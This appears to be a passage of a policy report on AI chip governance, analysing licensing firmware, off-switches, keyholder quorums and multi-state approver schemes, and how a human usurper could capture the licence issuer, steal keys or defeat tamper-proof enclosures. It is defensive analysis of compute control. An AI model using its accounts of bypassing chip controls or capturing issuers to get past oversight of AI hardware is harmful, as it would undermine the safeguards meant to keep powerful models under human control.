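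Ansari argues that chip security need not be perfect, as long as bypassing it costs companies and non-state groups more than complying and leaves evidence when a state does it. Evidence deters a government that wants others to believe it is keeping to a treaty, but it would hardly deter an armed group occupying a data centre that police have already surrounded, because the group has little left to hide. Against that group, the chip has to resist the attack or disable itself.

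Estimates of how well a chip could resist tampering are speculative, because nobody has built one of these off-switches. Ansari classes them as technically plausible but still in need of research and development. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that security mechanisms on AI chips will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair, unless there is a major effort, which might include replacing millions of insecure chips. Confidential computing, an existing technology that protects data while a chip processes it, is not generally designed to stop sophisticated physical attacks, and researchers have shown that people with access to the hardware can defeat it.

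### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has restricted what its chips can do in order to discourage cryptocurrency miners. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the new RTX 3060 graphics card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia wanted more of the cards to go to gamers.

Nvidia did not limit chips that customers already owned, so this is not a precedent for adding licences to them. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* records the company's statement from the time. When Nvidia extended the limit to other models, its *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* specified that the limit applied only to newly manufactured cards with a special label. To get owners to install licensing firmware on chips they already have, Petrie suggests legal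 compulsion, or making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases.

The limit on Ethereum mining with the RTX 3060 failed within three weeks. The card went on sale on 25 February 2021, and on 16 March Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported that Nvidia had released a driver without the limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* explains that owners only had to install this test version of the driver. Nobody had to steal a key or recruit an employee, because Nvidia had published the driver by mistake.

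Licensing firmware would be simpler in one way, since it would not have to distinguish mining from other work. But a similar mistake could be permanent on seized chips. Petrie warns that if the manufacturer signs and releases a flawed version, chips that have not received a later update could keep using it indefinitely, and the usurper would have no reason to install that update.

### Why nuclear weapons got code locks

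The United States faced a similar problem in the late 1950s, when it stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. American soldiers guarded the weapons, but some of the weapons were already on allied aircraft. An allied unit that wanted to use one without permission only had to overcome the guards.

*Command and Control* (2013), Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear weapons safety, describes a visit to one of these bases by Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Agnew found one young American with a rifle guarding several armed planes. He pressed for a coded lock, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

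A permissive action link blocks a nuclear weapon's arming system until someone enters the right code. Because the code was held elsewhere, attackers could no longer get a usable bomb just by overpowering the guard. They also had to get the code or find specialists who could bypass the lock, while American forces tried to recover the weapon. Later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes.

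The lock does not stop people who already know the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years. The Air Force has denied this.

### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory but not the codes to use them. About 1,900 were strategic warheads for 176 long-range missiles and a fleet of bombers. Thousands more were smaller weapons, which had gone to Russia by May 1992. The Ukrainian government took over the administration of the forces that looked after the strategic weapons, but Moscow kept the launch codes and the system for sending them.

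Ukraine could guard the warheads, refuse to give them up, and perhaps physically prevent Russia from launching them. Experts estimated that Ukraine would have needed anywhere from several months to well over a year to gain the ability to launch them itself, and some doubted that it could maintain a working arsenal at all.

Those who expected quick results emphasised Ukraine's expertise. Its factories had built 46 of the missiles and made guidance systems for others. Sceptics replied that building missiles had not given Ukraine the same experience with warheads, which Russian institutes had designed and serviced. The estimates were also for different goals. Firing a missile at its existing target, retargeting it, and taking a warhead apart to build another weapon would each have required different work.

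Ukraine is not known to have bypassed the codes, so nobody found out who was right. In January 1994 it agreed with Russia and the United States to give up the warheads in return for security assurances, compensation and fuel for its nuclear power stations. The codes weakened its bargaining position, but money, diplomatic pressure and the cost of maintaining the weapons also influenced the decision. The case is good evidence that a state can possess weapons for more than two years without controlling them, but not that the locks would have withstood a determined attempt to break them.

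Chip licences are weaker than the locks on those warheads in one respect. Ukraine needed a code before it could use even one warhead, but the occupiers of a data centre can use its chips until the licences run out, which may be long enough to achieve their aims.

However, chip licences have an advantage over warhead locks because an attacker must defeat many of them. A single usable warhead would have made Ukraine a nuclear power, but someone who needs a thousand AI chips gains little from unlocking one. A state might have the engineers and the years to unlock a thousand. An armed group whose licences expire in a week would do better to look for a way to get them renewed.

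## Taking control of the authority that issues keys and licences

The simplest way for a usurper to get licences renewed is to take control of the authority that issues them. The staff can keep signing licences as before, and the chips will accept them because they are genuine. The usurper doesn't have to steal a signing key, break into chips or hold keyholders captive.

### What control of the issuer is worth

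A usurper who controls the issuer can license any chips they have seized, let other people's licences lapse, and replace keyholders who object. Stealing a copy of the licence key gives less control, because the thief can license chips but can't stop the real issuer from renewing everyone else's licences.

Suppose the developer in the running example has a rival that also runs 100,000 chips on weekly licences. If the issuer stops answering the rival's requests, the rival's chips will stop within about a week, unless the rival has saved some licences. Shutting the chips down by force would take enough officers to enter all of the rival's data centres, and any of those officers might ask why. Letting the licences lapse takes only one office, which can blame the delay on a backlog. A usurper who controls the issuer may therefore need fewer people than if the chips had no licences.

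Requiring a quorum at the issuer doesn't solve this. If m of n officials must sign each licence, then

officials needed to issue a licence = m

officials needed to block one = n − m + 1

If three of five officials must approve each licence, a usurper needs three of them either to license their own chips or to block a rival's. If all five must approve, the usurper needs all five to license their own chips, but only one loyal official to block every licence for the rival. Blocking also requires less of the officials, because someone who leaves a request in the queue may believe that a colleague is still checking it, and so doesn't count as a willing participant.

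### Command, force and legal orders

A usurper can gain control of an issuer by lawful command, by force or through a legal order.

Under lawful command, someone who already has authority over the issuer uses it for their own ends. A president might appoint a loyalist to head a licensing agency, much as the chief executive in the running example can instruct the administrator who issues the cards. In a forcible takeover, armed people install new management. A legal order leaves a company's managers in their jobs but requires them to use their keys, change their product or stop serving someone.

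Each of these methods leaves different people able to refuse. Staff who receive a lawful command may see nothing wrong with it. An armed takeover is obvious, so foreign institutions that deal with the issuer can react. If a company receives a legal order, its lawyers can challenge it and its engineers may decline to carry it out. A usurper can also combine the methods, as Libya's western authorities did in 2024 when they backed a decree with armed men.

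### The struggle for Libya's central bank

Libya has rival administrations in the west and east, but both depended on the central bank in Tripoli, which received the country's oil money and paid state salaries. Sadiq al-Kabir had run it since 2011. Reuters' *Libya central bank showdown risks spiralling into wider crisis* (2024) reports that he fell out with the western prime minister, Abdulhamid al-Dbeibah, over spending and other issues, and seemed to be moving closer to the military commander who controls the east.

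In August 2024 armed men besieged the bank's headquarters, reportedly to make Kabir resign. Bloomberg dates the siege to Sunday 18 August, while New Era's *Libya central bank ‘suspends all operations’* puts it a week earlier. The earlier date fits better with a warning on 12 August from the US envoy, Richard Norland, that Libya could lose access to international financial markets if Kabir were replaced by force.

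Early on 18 August, kidnappers seized the central bank's head of information technology, Musab Msallem, outside his home. Although its governor was still in his post, the bank stopped work and said it would not resume until Msallem was free. He returned within hours, according to Al-Monitor's *Libya*, and the bank reopened the next day. Nobody has established who took him or what they wanted.

Late that Sunday, the presidential council in Tripoli issued a decree replacing Kabir with Mohamed al-Shukri, a former deputy governor (TRT Afrika, *Libya’s powerful central bank governor al-Kabir sacked*, 2024). Al-Shukri rejected the appointment. The parliament in the east insisted only it could choose a governor and confirmed Kabir. On 26 August a committee under another deputy governor, Abdelfattah Ghaffar, took over the bank's headquarters with help from government forces (Menas, *Escalating CBL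 crisis disrupts Libya’s financial stability*, 2024). The eastern authorities retaliated by shutting oil production, which fell from 985,000 barrels a day to 591,000 in two days.

By 30 August Kabir and other senior officials had reportedly fled the country in fear of their lives. Menas reports that Kabir took critical operating codes with him. The new board had the building and the bank's verified Facebook page, but on 28 August it had to appeal to Kabir for the codes it needed to make transfers. Kabir still controlled the bank's website. When the board told commercial banks to pay state salaries from their own reserves, he used the site to tell them to ignore people "impersonating" board members. According to Libya Herald (2024), one commercial bank announced that it could no longer buy foreign currency, accept cheques or transfer money through the central bank.

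The missing codes did not stop the board for long. On 12 September, 17 days after the takeover, Kabir said from Istanbul that the board had gained control of domestic payments, including salaries (The New Arab, *Libya still cut off from foreign banks, ousted central banker says*, 2024). He had little reason to exaggerate his opponents' success. It is unclear how they managed without his codes. The staff had gone back to work, though Kabir had accused militias of forcing employees to return by kidnapping their relatives.

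Foreign banks were a harder problem for the board. Kabir said that more than 30 major institutions had suspended all transactions and that the central bank could not reach its money abroad. The board denied that foreign banks had cut it off, and its compliance director claimed on 15 September that it had re-established ties with them, according to The North Africa Post's *Libya*. Kabir wanted his job back and may have overstated the boycott, but the US State Department had reported on 30 August that some banks had temporarily suspended dealings. The board could not do without foreign banks because buyers of Libyan oil paid in dollars through New York.

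Neither side kept the governorship. By 17 October Naji Issa was meeting commercial bankers as governor, according to the Central Bank of Libya. His deputy was Marai al-Barassi, whom the eastern parliament had backed for the post in August.

### Myanmar's money in New York

Myanmar's generals met the same obstacle more quickly. They seized power on 1 February 2021. Reuters' *U.S. blocked Myanmar junta attempt to empty $1 billion New York Fed* (2021) reports that on 4 February the generals tried to move about $1 billion that the country's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, citing three people familiar with the matter.

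The Fed's safeguards first blocked the transfer. US officials then stalled until an executive order from President Biden let them block it indefinitely. Radio Free Asia's *Denying Junta Access to Myanmar’s Foreign Reserves Seen as Key Anti-Coup Goal* dates the freeze to 10 February, so officials' deliberate delay held up the transfer for up to six days.

The junta had a much easier time inside Myanmar, where it installed a new central bank governor and detained the reformist deputy governor, Bo Bo Nge, according to South China Morning Post's *Myanmar coup*. Radio Free Asia cites an estimate that Myanmar had another $5.7 billion in other countries. The Fed's refusal did not protect that money, and activists urged those countries to follow the American example.

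### Why a chip is not a foreign bank

The Libyan board and the Burmese junta each took over an institution, but some of the instructions they could then issue took effect only if people abroad carried them out. Those people had learned of the takeover from the news, and nobody in Tripoli or Naypyidaw could fire them. Similarly, DigiNotar's signatures became useless when browser makers stopped accepting them, even though the Dutch state was running the company by then.

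Chip licences work more like Libya's domestic payments, because no outside institution comparable to a foreign bank stands between the issuer and the chip. A licence issued after soldiers seize the issuer's office is just as valid as one issued before. Designers could require outsiders' signatures as well, but they would have to build this in before the takeover.

Outsiders also need a reason to refuse. Foreign banks hesitated in Libya partly because two rival bodies claimed the right to appoint the central bank's governor. If a president with the undisputed right to appoint the head of a licensing agency installed a loyalist, most outsiders would probably treat it as an ordinary change of management.

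### Making a company use its keys

An iPhone installs only system software that Apple has signed, so Apple's signing key does the same job as a chip manufacturer's firmware key. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a phone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI wanted Apple to write and sign a version of the software that would not erase the phone's data after ten wrong passcodes.

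Apple refused. One of its managers told the court that the work would take six to ten employees between two and four weeks, and current and former employees told the New York Times that some engineers might resign rather than do it. The government dropped the case in late March after someone outside Apple gave it another way into the phone, so no appeals court decided whether a company must sign software against its will.

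A later British order concerned keys that Apple did not have. With Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature, users' devices create and store the keys to their online data, so Apple can't read the data even if it receives a lawful request, as The Record explains. In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to make access possible. *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025), by FIPR, a British research foundation, describes this as a blanket order covering users worldwide. The law forbids companies to reveal such notices, so Apple could not disclose the order, and the public learned of it in February through a leak to the Washington Post.

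Apple then withdrew the feature for new British users instead of building a way in. In August 2025 the US government announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. But the Home Office issued another notice in the second half of the year, reportedly for British customers only. Apple challenged the second notice before a tribunal in July 2026, according to CyberInsider, which cites the Financial Times.

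Apple did not hold the keys, so the order could not make it hand them over. An authority that issues chip licences can't protect itself this way, because it needs its key all the time. A secrecy rule like the British one would also help a usurper hide from rivals and foreign governments that the issuer had received new instructions.

Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 suggest that a government can stop a company's service far more easily than it can make the company change it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, while the company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. ASIS International's *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk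 and to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make it remove its safeguards, but Anthropic still refused.

In March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and by June it had completed about two-thirds of the move to competitors, its chief technology officer told MeriTalk. Anthropic kept its own rules in place by refusing, but it could not stop the Pentagon from looking for a company with fewer objections.

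Courts split over the supply-chain label. In August a California judge set it aside under one statute, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld it 2–1 under another. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to decline certain tasks as manipulating its design, regardless of the company's motive. By similar reasoning, a government might be able to exclude a chipmaker whose chips won't run without a foreign partner's approval.

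In the other dispute, the government got what it wanted within hours. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, which it did that day. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

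That order worked without anyone at Anthropic having to support its purpose. Apple's cases fit the same pattern, since the company resisted writing new software for the FBI and responded to the British order by withdrawing a feature. But a licensing authority would have fewer practical grounds for resisting, because it already issues and refuses licences as part of its ordinary work. It would not have to take weeks to write new software, and a system that signs thousands of licences a second does not need an engineer to approve each one.

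### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia came under pressure from two governments in the summer of 2025. US policymakers were considering ways to track or disable exported chips. Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that China's internet regulator had summoned the company over what it called serious security issues, citing claims that Nvidia's chips could already be tracked and shut down remotely.

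Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that its chips had any of these and called a built-in off-switch a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia published the statement in both English and Chinese. Nvidia had a commercial motive, because it wanted to keep selling chips in China, but its objection to a single point of failure applies to any licence issuer that one person can command.

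Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a way to listen in. The government planned to split each chip's key between the standards agency NIST and part of the Treasury, so that neither could use it alone. Both agencies answered to the president, so the split gave less protection against a dishonest president than against a dishonest official.

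Nvidia already has some central power over its chips, because it can sign firmware for every one it makes. But an owner can normally decline an update and keep using the chip, whereas a chip that needs an operating licence eventually stops working unless the licence is renewed.

Other critics worry more about governments than hackers. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, warns of function creep, the gradual expansion of a tool's use beyond its original purpose. Her example is facial recognition that police adopt to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. A government with control over chips could likewise shut down ordinary businesses to favour their competitors. Vipra adds that the United States could impose such controls on the whole world, because all the most advanced AI chips use American technology. Other countries would be unable to check whether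 it was making unrestricted chips for itself.

She expects foreign rivals to respond by developing their own chips. The controls would then fail at their main purpose, but governments could still monitor and restrict everyone who kept using the controlled chips. That could be enough for a head of government trying to take power at home, because their main rivals may be domestic companies.

Supporters of central control fear that without it nobody could stop a dangerous project in time. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" to block training runs above a set size, with offline licensing as one of its tools. They also want regulators to be able to change the threshold quickly, and cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its thresholds without full parliamentary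 approval. Requiring fewer approvals would help regulators respond to a sudden danger, but it would also leave a usurper with fewer people to win over.

Petrie and colleagues, who designed the guarantee processor, concede that a worldwide system for controlling AI chips would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main answer is to require several major states to approve every rule. They also describe a version that can only verify how people use chips, not stop them, and argue that it would give states no new coercive power. With such chips, the issuer would have no off-switch for a usurper to seize, but the chips also couldn't stop an armed group that had taken over a data centre and didn't mind being detected.

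Another proposal, *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), would give the decision to the people an AI system affects. Supporters and opponents of an AI agent would contribute a special currency, and the agent would get a signed licence for its computing only if support was strong enough. To reward broad support over wealth, the scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each would count for (5 × 2)² = 100 and defeat one opponent who gives 36 units, which count for only 36, even though the opponent contributed more.

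This depends on somebody checking that each contributor is a different person. If the opponent could register nine false identities and contribute 4 units through each, the same 36 units would count for (9 × 2)² = 324 and stop the agent. Chandra and colleagues assume that a separate system prevents this, and they exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. The office that registers people would become another issuing authority worth seizing.

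### How many people a head of government needs

A hypothetical national agency issues weekly chip licences, and the head of government appoints its director. Each week, three of five officials must present cards to approve a list of chips. An administrator looks after the HSM and issues the cards. The times below are rough estimates.

| Who | What the usurper needs from them | How they can refuse | How fast the usurper can replace them |
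|---|---|---|---|
| Agency director | Instructions to license some chips and not others | Resign or warn the public | Within a day, by naming an acting director |
| Three of the five cardholders | Their cards and PINs | Withhold them | Within days, if the administrator issues new cards |
| HSM administrator | New cards | Refuse or flee with the passwords | Days or weeks; Libya's new board restarted domestic payments within 17 days |
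| Judges | Nothing | Suspend the instructions if somebody sues | Usually not at all, but a final ruling can take months |
| Chip manufacturer | Nothing, unless the usurper wants new firmware | Go to court or stop supplying | Months, judging by the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic |

If the cardholders refuse, the head of government needs two willing participants: a director to give the instructions and an administrator to issue new cards. If everyone below the director believes that the licences are for a genuine emergency programme, the director is the only willing participant needed, and if the director believes it too, none is needed.

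Officials whom a usurper can replace can delay him but not stop him. On 20 October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, but the next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor that evening. Public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. The refusals mattered because the investigation could start again, whereas nobody could undo what a usurper did with a powerful AI model in those two weeks.

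Being able to replace people also improves the odds of recruiting enough of them. Suppose that one person in ten would knowingly help and that each person decides independently. A usurper who needs the help of three particular people has a one in a thousand chance of getting it. If the usurper can try up to ten people in each of the three posts, the chance rises to about 28%. A head of government who starts with known loyalists would do better still, although each person who refuses might warn others.

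An administrator who fled with the only means of unlocking the licence key could do more to stop the usurper than any cardholder. With the embedded off-switch, the usurper's chips would stop along with everyone else's once their allowances ran out. But if the issuer had kept backups, as Petrie advised, a new director could send someone to fetch a backup.

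## Designs that make willing consent necessary, and the count each gives

To make a usurper recruit people and win their willing consent, designers have to give something the usurper needs to people whom the usurper can't rob, threaten, deceive or replace. Each remedy below blocks some of the ways to get past a key without its holder's consent, but most also make it easier for the rightful owners to lock themselves out.

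### Separation and number

Suppose a thief has a one in ten chance of stealing any given card, and the developer's five keyholders keep their cards in different places, so that each theft succeeds or fails independently. There are ten ways to choose three cards from five, so the chance of stealing exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081. Adding the chances of stealing four (0.00045) and all five (0.00001) gives a 0.0086 chance of stealing at least three, or about one in 117.

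If all five cards are in one safe, and the thief has a one in ten chance of robbing it, the chance of getting a quorum is also one in ten, almost 12 times as high. Raising the quorum makes no difference, because anyone who opens the safe has every card.

| Where the cards are | Cards required | Chance that a thief gets enough |
|---|---|---|
| One safe | 3 of 5 | 0.1 |
| One safe | 5 of 5 | 0.1 |
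| Two safes, with three cards and two | 3 of 5 | 0.1 |
| Three safes, with two cards, two and one | 3 of 5 | 0.028 |
| Five safes | 3 of 5 | 0.0086 |
| Five safes | 5 of 5 | 0.00001 |

A second safe adds nothing here, because one of the two must contain at least three cards.

Cards in five buildings can still share a weakness. An administrator who can issue replacements can defeat the whole quorum, and so can a government whose police can search all five buildings. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the usurper controls something of this kind. The total chance of failure is then

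0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.028,

and the shared weakness accounts for about 70% of it. Requiring all five cards would remove nearly all the rest, but the total could not fall below 0.02. A developer whose cards are already in separate places would therefore gain more from giving the keyholders different employers, issuers and police forces than from adding more keyholders.

### Keyholders in different countries

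A quorum that spans several countries puts the keyholders under different police forces, but the foreign keyholders also need their own card issuer. If an administrator in the usurper's country can replace a foreign keyholder's card, the border gives no protection. Each country should therefore have its own HSM and signing key, and the chip should require several separate signatures. Petrie and Aarne give sample code that checks each signature against a list of authorised parties, ignores a second signature from the same party, and accepts an update once it has found enough. The code can count only keys, so it treats a usurper who controls three of them as three parties.

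Under this arrangement, anyone who controls only one country cannot use the issuer route, and theft is much harder. Coercion is still partly possible, because an organiser can hire gangs abroad and a powerful state can threaten its allies. An official who signs because a stronger country threatens sanctions is not a willing participant. Five countries may provide little more protection than one if the other four depend on it for their defence.

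The count also depends on how many signatures a licence needs. Petrie and colleagues consider chip licences that need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If any one of five will do, no government can shut down another's chips, because each can license its own. But a head of government who usurps power and controls the licensing body at home needs nobody abroad to keep chips running. If all five must sign, the usurper needs four foreign signatures, but any one of the five governments can stop everyone's chips. The choice depends on whether designers are more worried about a usurper running chips or stopping other people's.

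None of this helps if the chips don't really check all five keys. Somebody has to put the public keys into the chips during assembly, and one willing employee there might be able to substitute the usurper's. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that representatives of each bloc of states watch production and that independent laboratories test a random sample. If they test one chip in 1,000, and the test always recognises an altered chip, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips is

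1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

A thousand chips are about enough to run 10,000 copies of a stolen model, so a 37% chance of missing them is uncomfortably high. Testing one chip in 200 would cut that chance to under 1%.

Rival blocs could also each make a guarantee processor for every chip. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A usurper would then need help at two manufacturers, one in each bloc. This might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%, which the same work describes as bearable. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs.

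### Separate keys for each batch, and shorter licences

Using a different licence key for each batch of chips, as Petrie proposes, may not limit a thief enough. Suppose the manufacturer uses ten keys and mixes the batches, so that each key works on a tenth of the developer's 100,000 chips. One stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips, ten times as many as the usurper needs to run the model. The manufacturer would need more than 100 keys for each to unlock fewer than 1,000 chips.

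The issuer would also have to store the keys separately. A hundred keys in one HSM, under one administrator, have the same weakness as five cards in one safe. Even with separate storage, batch keys don't stop someone who controls the issuer and can use all of them.

Shorter licences stop seized chips sooner, but they make owners more vulnerable to an ordinary breakdown. For example, if owners renew on different days and have no spare licences, a two-day outage at the issuer would stop the chips of every owner whose licence expires during those two days.

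| Licence length | Average time left when a usurper arrives | Chips that stop, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 100,000 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | about 29,000 |
| 30 days | 15 days | about 6,700 |

Frequent renewal also burdens data centre staff. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so that licences can enter a sealed data centre without anything leaving by the same path. This would work for licences that the issuer can write unprompted, but not for the embedded off-switch, which has to send out a random number before each renewal.

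Short licences do nothing to prevent a usurper from taking over the issuer, and they make doing so more valuable. A usurper who controls the issuer can stop an owner who needs a new licence every day sooner than one who needs a new licence every month.

### Erasing secrets when someone opens the case

A tamper-proof enclosure prevents one kind of theft, the extraction of a key. If it also disables the chip when opened, it can stop an owner from physically removing the licence check.

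Petrie and Aarne distinguish enclosures that respond to tampering from those that only show it has happened. Showing it is enough when inspectors can visit and punish the owner. A broken seal won't deter an armed group or a head of government who is no longer acting in secret, so the device has to disable itself before they can get past the controls. Its sensors need a battery to keep working if somebody cuts the power.

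In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne knew of four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate. The remedy therefore looks much better against a chief executive or an ordinary armed group than against the head of a technologically advanced state.

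AI chips are also harder to enclose than the small processors in HSMs. A single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air, liquid or heat through without letting tools in. Enclosing a whole rack would be quicker to build, but someone who got inside could reach every chip in it. False alarms would also be expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000 destroyed its chip by mistake each year, the developer with 100,000 individually enclosed chips would lose 100 of them.

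Erasure does not stop a usurper who uses the key where it is stored, as DigiNotar's intruder did, or who controls the people entitled to use it.

### Public logs and outside vetoes

With a public log, the issuer has to add every licence or approval to a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly edit. Browsers adopted a similar system for website certificates in the years after DigiNotar's collapse. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates without proof of logging. Designers could build chips to require the same proof with each licence.

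A log takes away secrecy, which a chief executive probably needs but an armed group occupying a data centre does not. An offline chip can check that the log's operator signed a receipt, but not that the operator then published the entry, so a usurper could recruit or coerce the operator to sign without publishing.

Readers of the log may also want to know that nobody has issued a particular licence. Petrie and colleagues point out that an issuer can prove it granted a licence by showing it, but proving that it didn't is much harder. For updates, Petrie and Aarne think such proof would probably require evidence from every device that contains the private key, and a single undisclosed backup would make that evidence worthless.

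A complete log protects people only if someone who reads it can stop what it reveals. Designers could give an outside party that power by requiring its signature on every licence renewal, so that it could revoke a licence by refusing to sign the next one. A head of government who had captured the national licensing body would then need at least one more willing participant, somewhere they could not appoint a replacement. Foreign banks had this kind of power over Libya's new central bank board.

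The outsider could also shut down a country's chips by refusing to sign, and few governments would agree to that. If the chips accepted a signature from either of two outsiders, a shutdown would be harder because both would have to refuse. But the usurper would then need to persuade only the more willing of the two.

The developer's card quorum cannot rely on revocation, because the chief executive runs the servers and could make them ignore a revocation notice. An outside organisation could instead keep one of the keys needed to decrypt the stored model. Withholding it would make the encrypted copy useless but would not affect copies already running.

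### Rules that no issuer can change

The baseline ruleset that a chip falls back on protects its owner from a usurper who controls the issuer. But the usurper gets the same rights, so those rights must not include what the usurper needs.

One proposed baseline would allow any computation on a small enough group of chips with a slow enough connection to the outside. This would restrict training a model more effectively than running one, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly during training, while separate copies of a finished model can work independently. The roughly 925 chips that run 10,000 copies could be split into ten groups of about 93, and together the copies would produce only about two megabytes of text a second. Blocking DeepSeek V3 would take a limit of about eight H100s, whose combined 640 gigabytes of memory is slightly too small for its 671 billion parameters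 at one byte each but could still hold smaller models.

Petrie and Aarne also warn that nobody could patch a flaw in a baseline without the users' cooperation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects baselines to be too difficult for early versions of the technology. It also considers letting owners decline updates, so that in practice rules could only become looser. Neither a captured issuer nor a legitimate one that had discovered a danger could then impose new restrictions on existing chips.

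Petrie and colleagues also describe a binding commitment, in which owners would tie their own chips to a ruleset for a fixed time and be unable to cancel it. A developer's board might commit its chips for a year to running only models with certain safeguards. A chief executive who decided to seize power in the third month could not get the rule lifted by pressuring an administrator or recruiting a keyholder, because nobody could lift it. They would have to wait for the commitment to expire, defeat the chips' controls or find other chips. The developer would also be stuck with any mistake in the rule until the year ended, and the board would have to renew the commitment before it ran out.

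### Five states as approvers

The most detailed plan for shared control is the approver scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. An approver is a party whose signature a chip requires before it accepts new rules or a renewal. All the approvers must sign a rule change, and each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months. If they can't agree on new rules, a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current ones.

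With five states, all five must sign a change and three must sign an extension. One refusal therefore blocks a change, and three refusals block an extension.

Suppose the five agree on rules that run until the end of March. In February the head of one government proposes a change that would let only that country's chips do large training runs. One other state refuses, so the proposal fails. In March the five can't agree on new rules, but three sign an extension, and all chips under the scheme continue for another three months. If only two had signed, every chip would have stopped or fallen back to its baseline, including those of the three states that refused.

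The lower threshold for extensions prevents blackmail. If extensions also needed all five signatures, any state could threaten to stop everyone's chips unless it got its way. The threat would be most credible from a state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips, because those would keep running.

Setting the threshold too low creates another problem. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and use them in a hidden data centre. The chips there could not know that newer rules existed. If an extension needs e signatures out of five, then

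states needed for a secret extension = e

states needed for a shutdown = 6 − e

With five approvers, the number of states needed to approve a request and the number needed to block one always add up to six, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. If the threshold is three, either abuse takes three states. With only three approvers the total is four, and under majority rule any two states can commit either abuse. Going from three approvers to five under majority rule therefore raises the number of conspirators needed from two to three.

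Attestation could reveal which rules a chip is using, but a state might claim that the chips in its hidden data centre had been lost in transit. Each state could also keep its signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Nobody has worked out the details.

The veto covers only changes to the rules, which leaves a large gap. If the current rules let any data centre run any model, an armed group that seizes a data centre needs no approval. It can also install the next extension, because the states sign the same one for everyone. The scheme increases the number of willing participants a usurper needs only if the existing rules already forbid what the usurper wants to do and the chips can detect it.

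A usurper might also need to get only one update approved, since an update can change who approves the next one. If five states signed a misleading security patch, it could give one of them sole control. The other four, having been tricked, would not count as willing participants. For their consent to be real, each would need its own experts to examine every update before signing.

Adding more states makes abuse harder but slows decisions, and the state least worried about a danger determines how strict the rules can be. A four-out-of-five vote would be faster and would stop a captured government from blocking a new safeguard, but it would also let four states target the fifth, for instance by slowing the type of chip it uses, so major powers would probably insist on a veto.

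All this assumes that the states continue to take part. *International Security Applications* models the choice as a game between two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the first bloc to break the agreement wins the race with probability p whenever there is no catastrophe, then breaking it pays only if

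1.5 × 0.9 × p > 1, or p > 0.74.

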